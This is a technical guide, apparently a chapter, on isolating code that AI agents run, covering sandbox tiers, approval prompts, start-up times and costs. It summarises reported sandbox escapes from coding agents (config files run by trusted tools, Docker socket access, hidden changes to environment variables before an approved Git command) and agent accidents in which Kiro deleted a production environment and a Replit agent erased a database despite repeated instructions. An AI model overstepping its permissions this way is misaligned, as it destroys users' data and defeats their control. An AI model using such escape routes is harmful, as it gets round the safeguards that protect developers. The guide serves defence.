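An analyst may want a chart or a spreadsheet as well as printed text. A file that is harmless inside the sandbox can become dangerous when a program outside opens it. An HTML report can contain JavaScript that runs in the analyst's browser, and a spreadsheet can contain formulas that contact other websites. Pickle files, which store Python objects, can run code when another Python program loads them.

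Coding agents are especially exposed because they work in the developer's real project folder. Code editors and Git automatically read settings from that folder, and some of those settings make them run commands.

Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, describe what the security company Pillar Security found when it tested four such agents over several months. In almost every case, the agent didn't have to break the sandbox. It only had to write something that a trusted program outside would later run, load or treat as safe. Miner (2026), in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*, lists the findings and the vendors' responses:

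| Product | Source of the problem | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Agent settings, Git data and a Python installation in the project folder | Fixed in versions 3.0.0 and 3.1.2 |
| Codex | A Git command that ran without approval | Fixed in version 0.95.0 |
| Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI | Access to the Docker socket | Cursor fixed it, OpenAI called the report informational, and the Gemini CLI team pointed to its documentation |
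| Antigravity | An automatic editor task and a permissive sandbox profile | Google downgraded both reports as difficult to exploit, and Pillar lists no fix |

The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* says three vendors released patches, but Miner lists fixes only for Cursor and Codex. The Docker socket and the permissive profile are a different kind of problem, because they weakened the sandbox from the start by giving the agent too much direct access.

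The other reported problems are harder to prevent with protected-file lists like those in Claude Code and Codex. In one case, Cursor ran a command from a Claude Code settings file because it also accepted that format. Each new tool on the developer's computer can add to the files that need protection.

A read-only rule may also fail. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026), code in Docker Sandboxes could write to host folders that the operator had attached as read-only.

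A stronger measure is to give the agent a separate copy of the project and review its changes before accepting them. Docker's sandboxes offer this as an option but otherwise edit the original folder. The review has to cover settings and hidden files as well as the requested code.

The data-analysis agent can have much stricter limits, because it needs only a few kinds of output. The code can return the totals as plain numbers, and the agent's program can draw the chart itself. If the code must produce a file, the program should accept only a simple format such as PNG, check the file's size and contents, and never run it.

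Printed text needs the same suspicion because it goes back to the model, so hostile code can print an instruction for the model to follow in its next step. Pillar Security's *Our Week of Sandbox Escapes Had Seven Real Work Examples* applies one principle to both the package-service incident and its own findings: the sandbox boundary is weak wherever a trusted component outside it uses something the agent can influence. In the running example, the model is one of those components because it can call tools that the sandbox doesn't cover.

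### When a person should approve

An agent that can send email or issue refunds needs permissions that would be dangerous if misused. The agent's program can wait for a person to approve each such action.

An accident at AWS illustrates the need to limit an agent's permissions. @IT's *「本番データベースが消えた」だけじゃない、AIコーディングエージェントがやらかした暴走“6選* (2026) summarises Docker's account of it. In December 2025, an AWS engineer used Amazon's coding agent Kiro to fix a minor bug. Kiro had an operator's permissions and deleted the entire production environment in order to rebuild it, which took a cost-reporting service in a Chinese region offline for 13 hours. AWS then required a colleague to review production changes made by AI.

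In the other accident, an agent from the company Replit erased a customer's production database, although the customer had told it eleven times in capital letters not to change anything. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones. This is more reliable than a written instruction because the agent can't delete a database it has no access to.

Approval prompts also have limits. Docker describes a flaw in Cursor that let hidden instructions change environment variables without the developer's knowledge. When the developer then approved an ordinary Git command, the changed variables caused it to run the attacker's code. The prompt showed the command accurately but did not show the changed variables.

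An approval prompt is more useful when the agent's program creates it outside the sandbox and it shows what the action will do. If the model tries to email the customer list, the prompt should show the outside address, the full message and the number of customer records attached. It should not rely on the model's summary, which an injected instruction may have shaped. Prompts should be rare, because people who have to approve every harmless query are likely to stop reading them.

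## Start-up time, price and combinations of tiers

A slow or expensive sandbox tempts developers to weaken it, for example by reusing one container for many calls. An agent may make ten tool calls to answer one question, so a half-second delay per call adds five seconds to the answer.

### How long each sandbox takes to start

RestrictedPython doesn't start a new process. Before running the model's code, it only has to check, rewrite and compile it, which is quick for a few lines. Its guards then slow down every loop and lookup as the code runs.

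The available figures for the other tiers come from different machines and cover different steps, so they give a rough scale, not a ranking. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) timed their own tool, which restricts a subprocess with Landlock and seccomp. In *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance*, Khan (2026) started each container 50 times from an image already on the machine. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) measured their own gVisor-based sandbox service. AWS published its own Firecracker results in the 2020 paper *Firecracker*, and *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021) later tested Firecracker inside larger systems.

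| Sandbox | Time | Machine and software | What the time covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted subprocess | About 6 ms | AMD Ryzen 5 5500U, Linux 6.18 | Running the tiny program `echo` | Wang and Zheng |
| Docker, solid-state disk | 554 ms | Azure server with 2 virtual processors and 8 GB of memory, Docker 28 | Starting a small Python image | Khan |
| Docker, hard disk | 1,334 ms | Same type of server | Same | Khan |
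| Docker Desktop | 1,859 ms | Mac with M1 Pro, Docker 28.4.0 | Same | Khan |
| gVisor, from a saved snapshot | 290–420 ms | Two AMD EPYC 7552 processors | Restoring a sandbox with a library already loaded | Sivaraman and colleagues |
| Firecracker alone | 125–150 ms | AWS m5d.metal server, Firecracker 0.20.0 | Starting a minimal Linux system | AWS |
| Firecracker inside containerd or OpenNebula | 700–1,300 ms | Published in 2021 | Starting a microVM with a container image | *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* |

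A Python interpreter takes longer to start than `echo`, so a real call to `run_python` would take more than 6 ms in a subprocess. On the same computer, Docker took roughly a quarter of a second to run `echo`, about 44 times as long as Sandlock.

Isolation accounts for little of Docker's start-up delay. Khan found that creating the namespaces took only about 8 ms, and that most of the time went on Docker's other preparations. A larger image barely slowed the start on a solid-state disk. He also found that Docker Desktop enforced processor limits loosely. Containers limited to 50% of a processor used 72% on average, and one reading reached 247%. A developer who tests limits against runaway code (attack 1) on a Mac should therefore test them again on the server.

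AWS's start-up figures for Firecracker depend on a reduced Linux kernel. Starting took 900 ms longer with Ubuntu's standard kernel. *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) compared 300 starts per platform and found Firecracker the slowest to start of three virtual machine monitors, whereas AWS had found it faster than QEMU. *Nanvix* (2026) reported starting about a hundred times faster than systems that boot Linux from scratch. The results come from the developers of this experimental operating system, but they suggest that much of a microVM's delay comes from starting Linux inside it.

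Memory overhead is small compared with what pandas needs. In AWS's 2020 tests, Firecracker used about 3 MB per microVM beyond the microVM's assigned memory, compared with 131 MB for QEMU. The guest kernel also takes up part of the assigned memory. Khan measured about 3.3 MB for a container running a small web server. Three such containers used three times as much, so they shared almost no memory.

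gVisor can also slow a program after it has started, because its imitation kernel handles the system calls. Podala Narasimha warns of this cost for programs that make many system calls but gives no figure. Adding up sales in pandas needs few system calls once the data is in memory. Importing pandas needs many, because Python has to open a large number of files. An operator should therefore time a complete call with and without gVisor.

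### Loading libraries can take longer than starting the sandbox

Sivaraman and colleagues timed imports of pandas, PyTorch (a machine-learning library) and NLTK (a text-processing library) from a large shared image. Each import took 2.74 to 7.28 seconds when Python had to compile the library's source into byte code first, and 1.00 to 2.80 seconds when the image already contained the byte code.

The full Docker command described earlier starts a fresh, read-only container for each call, so Python can't save compiled byte code for the next one. If the image lacks the byte code, Python compiles the library again on every call. The developer should check that the image includes it.

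A missing image causes a much longer delay. In the same tests, a sandbox that had to download an image with all three libraries took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15 seconds to download and unpack the layer containing the libraries. The operator should put the image on every host before the first call arrives.

On Lambda, the delay depends on whether an idle environment is available. Creating a new one takes from under 100 ms to over a second, according to AWS's guide to the execution environment lifecycle. When Lambda reuses an environment, the component that finds it responds within 10 ms in 99.9% of cases, according to AWS's 2020 paper. Libraries such as pandas are then usually still loaded, so the model's code can start almost at once if it runs in the handler's own process. A child process would have to import them again.

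AWS advertises "near-instant" launch for its newer Lambda MicroVMs but doesn't give a time. A customer quoted on the same page, an architect at Siemens, says his team's environment "spins up in seconds".

### What 10,000 calls a day cost

Lambda charges for each request and for *GB-seconds*, which are gigabytes of assigned memory multiplied by seconds of running time. CloudZero, a company that sells cloud-cost software, lists prices of $0.0000166667 per GB-second and $0.20 per million requests. Suppose the data-analysis agent makes 10,000 calls a day, each lasting 2 seconds with 512 MB of memory:

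- *Running time.* 10,000 calls × 2 seconds × 0.5 GB is 10,000 GB-seconds a day, or 300,000 in a 30-day month. This costs $5.00.
- *Requests.* 300,000 requests a month cost $0.06.

The total is $5.06 a month before Lambda's free allowance. The allowance covers 400,000 GB-seconds and a million requests a month, so the bill would be zero if the account ran nothing else on Lambda. Metronome, a billing software company, lists a 20% lower price per GB-second for Lambda's Arm processors, which would reduce the $5.06 to $4.06.

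AWS bills for the time Lambda spends loading a function in a new environment, according to Vantage's *What is AWS Lambda-GB-Second-ARM?*. The calculation leaves out storage, logs, data transfer and the extra charge for tenant isolation.

Choosing the smallest memory setting doesn't necessarily save money. Lambda assigns processor capacity in proportion to memory, so a function with 512 MB gets less than a third of a virtual processor. If the 2 seconds are all computation, a function with 1,769 MB would finish in about 0.6 seconds for almost the same price.

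### What a runaway agent could cost

Suppose a faulty or hijacked agent starts 1,000 calls at once, the most AWS allows by default, and each contains an endless loop. If the developer has set the time limit to 30 minutes, the maximum since 2026, the calls use 1,000 × 1,800 seconds × 0.5 GB, or 900,000 GB-seconds. This costs $15.00, or $7.50 with the old maximum of 15 minutes.

The larger danger is an agent that replaces every call as soon as it ends. Lambda then bills for 1,000 running calls all day:

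| Simultaneous calls | Time limit per call | Cost of one batch | Cost of a full day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 minutes | $15.00 | $720 |
| 1,000 | 10 seconds | $0.08 | $720 |
| 20 | 10 seconds | Less than $0.01 | $14.40 |

These figures leave out the free allowance, as well as request charges, which would add less than $2 a day. With the largest memory setting, 10,240 MB, every figure would be 20 times as high, so unnoticed use over a weekend could cost almost $29,000.

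Capping the number of simultaneous calls limits the daily bill. A shorter time limit makes each batch cheaper, but the agent can still run up the bill by starting new calls. A cap of 20 would still suit the ordinary workload, since 10,000 two-second calls spread over a day average only 0.23 running at once.

The cap creates a smaller problem, because one runaway agent can occupy all 20 places and block everyone else. The agent's program should therefore also limit each user. On an operator's own server, a runaway agent would use up processor time and memory without increasing the bill.

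### What each tier costs in usefulness

| | Packages | State between calls | Longest run | Main work for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RestrictedPython | Only what the developer has approved | Whatever the application keeps | No built-in limit | Reviewing functions and new Python versions |
| Subprocess | Anything installed for it | Files, if the developer keeps the folder | Set by the developer | Accounts, limits and kernel rules |
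| Fresh Docker container | Anything in the image | None | Set by the developer | Images, kernel and Docker updates |
| Lambda function | 250 MB, or a 10 GB image | None that the code can rely on | 30 minutes | Permissions and clean-up |
| Lambda MicroVM | Anything in the image | Memory and files | 8 hours | Permissions and session records |

Developers can't always predict which packages the model will need. Sivaraman and colleagues found that the agent imported new packages after its first step in 30.8% of the 6,833 sessions they examined. In one session, the agent classified product reviews, then decided to plot them and finally to sort them by topic, and each new task needed more libraries.

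Such a session would fail in an offline container when it reached a missing package. However, a single set of packages built around NumPy, pandas and scikit-learn was the best starting point for 83% of a sample of 9,325 scripts. An image with the common data libraries would probably meet most requests to `run_python`, and the operator can check the logs for repeated failures and add the missing packages.

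Keeping state between calls matters most when the data is slow to load. If a table takes 20 seconds to load, answering ten questions, each in a fresh container, takes more than three minutes of loading. Keeping the table in memory between questions removes nearly all of that time.

### Pools, snapshots and reuse

A *pool* is a set of sandboxes that the operator starts in advance. Each call takes one, and the operator starts a replacement. Lambda keeps a small pool of microVMs on each server, and the Kubernetes project Agent Sandbox also offers pools.

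The number of spare sandboxes needed is the rate of new calls multiplied by the time one sandbox takes to start. AWS's paper gives the example of one spare microVM for every eight calls per second, with a start-up time of 125 ms. With Khan's 554 ms for Docker, eight calls per second would need four or five spare containers on average, and more to handle sudden bursts.

A *snapshot* saves the memory of a sandbox after it has loaded its libraries. Restoring the snapshot is faster than importing the libraries again, but larger snapshots take longer to restore. In tests by Sivaraman and colleagues, restoring took 0.32 seconds plus 0.0031 seconds per megabyte, or about 0.63 seconds for a 100 MB snapshot. Adding a library to the snapshot saves time overall only if enough calls use it to make up for the delay it adds to the others.

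Their system, Readie, keeps several small snapshots and chooses the one expected to be quickest for each script. With 33 snapshots, it prepared a sandbox in an average of 0.77 seconds for scripts similar to those it had been planned for, and 1.86 seconds for unfamiliar ones. The gain for users was more modest because the agent's code itself took most of the running time. On three sets of data-analysis tasks, the total fell from 4.40 hours to 3.35.

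Neither method weakens the protection against attack 6 if the operator destroys each sandbox after one call and takes every snapshot before any untrusted code runs, because hostile code then cannot leave anything behind.

A faster method on Linux is to load the libraries once in a parent process, which then duplicates itself for each call. Wang and Zheng measured about half a millisecond per copy. The model's code runs only in the copies, so it can't alter the parent's memory. But each copy starts with everything in the parent's memory, so the parent must not hold secrets or be the agent's own process.

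Reusing a sandbox after untrusted code has run saves time because its loaded libraries, open files and running processes stay in place, but hostile code may have changed any of them. Readie offers reuse as an option by sending calls with the same session identifier to the same sandbox.

### RestrictedPython inside a container

AgentRun, an open-source library for running code written by models, combines RestrictedPython with a Docker container. If hostile code gets past RestrictedPython's guards, it reaches the container's files and processes instead of the agent's memory, where the API key is. This works only if the developer runs both the code and the guards inside the container.

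The container also limits resources, which RestrictedPython doesn't. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, a guide to smolagents, describes a similar gap in that framework's own Python filter. If the developer permits the image library Pillow, code can fill the disk with thousands of pictures without breaking the filter's rules. A container with a read-only file system and 64 MB of temporary space would prevent this.

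If the code gets past RestrictedPython's guards, the container can't stop it from exploiting a flaw in the host's kernel or printing customer records that it was allowed to read. RestrictedPython adds a barrier but limits the packages the code can use. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for a tool that only evaluates short formulas. For general data analysis, most developers would do better to drop RestrictedPython and strengthen the container.

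### A restricted subprocess inside a microVM

A microVM that serves a whole session can run each call in its own restricted process. The restrictions protect the server program inside the microVM, including any credentials in its memory, and the operator can delete each call's folder afterwards. If the code escapes the restrictions through a flaw in the guest kernel, the microVM still isolates it from the host.

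However, the guest kernel enforces all the subprocess rules. An attacker who takes over that kernel can access everything else in the microVM, including data from earlier calls and the server program's credentials. The microVM also doesn't limit what those credentials permit outside it.

Wang and Zheng consider a microVM the right choice when hostile customers share a machine, because their tool, Sandlock, does not protect against kernel flaws. Sandlock could run inside the microVM and divide a task into stages with different permissions. For example, one process could read `orders.csv` without network access and pass only the totals to a second process, which fetches exchange rates and cannot open the file. Hostile code in the first process could still hide customer data in the totals.

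### A container inside a virtual machine

Many operators already run Docker on a rented cloud server, which is usually a virtual machine. The virtual machine protects the cloud provider and its other customers, but it doesn't protect the operator's secrets, such as the API key, if the agent runs on the same server. Code that escapes the container through a kernel flaw is then inside the same virtual machine as the agent.

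The virtual machine protects the key only if it separates the model's code from the agent. Kata Containers does this by starting a small virtual machine for the sandbox. Alternatively, the operator can run the containers on a second server that holds no secrets. A kernel flaw then exposes only the machine that runs the model's code. Neither arrangement prevents theft over an open network or misuse of a database login given to the code.

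An extra layer can also introduce weaknesses. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Weissman and colleagues in which one processor side channel leaked data between Firecracker microVMs but did not work without them. This is no reason to avoid microVMs, which stop attacks that are far more common, but it means the protection from two layers isn't simply the sum of what each provides.

### Sandboxing the tool or the whole agent

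In all the arrangements so far, the agent's program stays outside the sandbox and sends in only the code the model writes. Hugging Face describes this setup for smolagents with E2B, a cloud service that runs sandboxes. The developer's computer calls the language model, and E2B runs the generated code and returns only the output, so the sandbox never needs the language model's API key.

This fails when the generated code itself has to call a model, for example because one agent directs several others. The guide's solution is to run the entire agent in the sandbox and pass in the developer's account token as an environment variable. The sandbox then confines all the agent's tools, including those that edit files, but hostile code can read the token.

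Coding agents need many tools, so they often run entirely inside a sandbox. Prasakis distinguishes two boundaries in SideKernel, his microVM sandbox. The boundary with the host protects the developer's other files, while the boundary with the network has to protect the project files inside the sandbox, since the agent can read all of them. A strong virtual machine with open internet access protects only the developer's other files.

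*Tracekit Box* (2026) presents a system that confines the whole agent without giving it the real credentials. Each job runs in its own Firecracker microVM, and the credentials stay outside, where the agent can use them only indirectly. A program outside the microVM also accepts or rejects each changed file. As with Docker's credential proxy, a hijacked agent can still misuse a credential's permissions while the job runs.

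A whole-agent sandbox usually starts once per session, so a start-up delay of one or two seconds hardly matters. But if `run_python` runs inside the same sandbox, the model's code again runs alongside the agent's memory and files. The data-analysis agent can avoid this by running in one sandbox for the whole session, with access to the language model and its approved tools, and running each `run_python` call in a fresh sandbox with no keys and no network.
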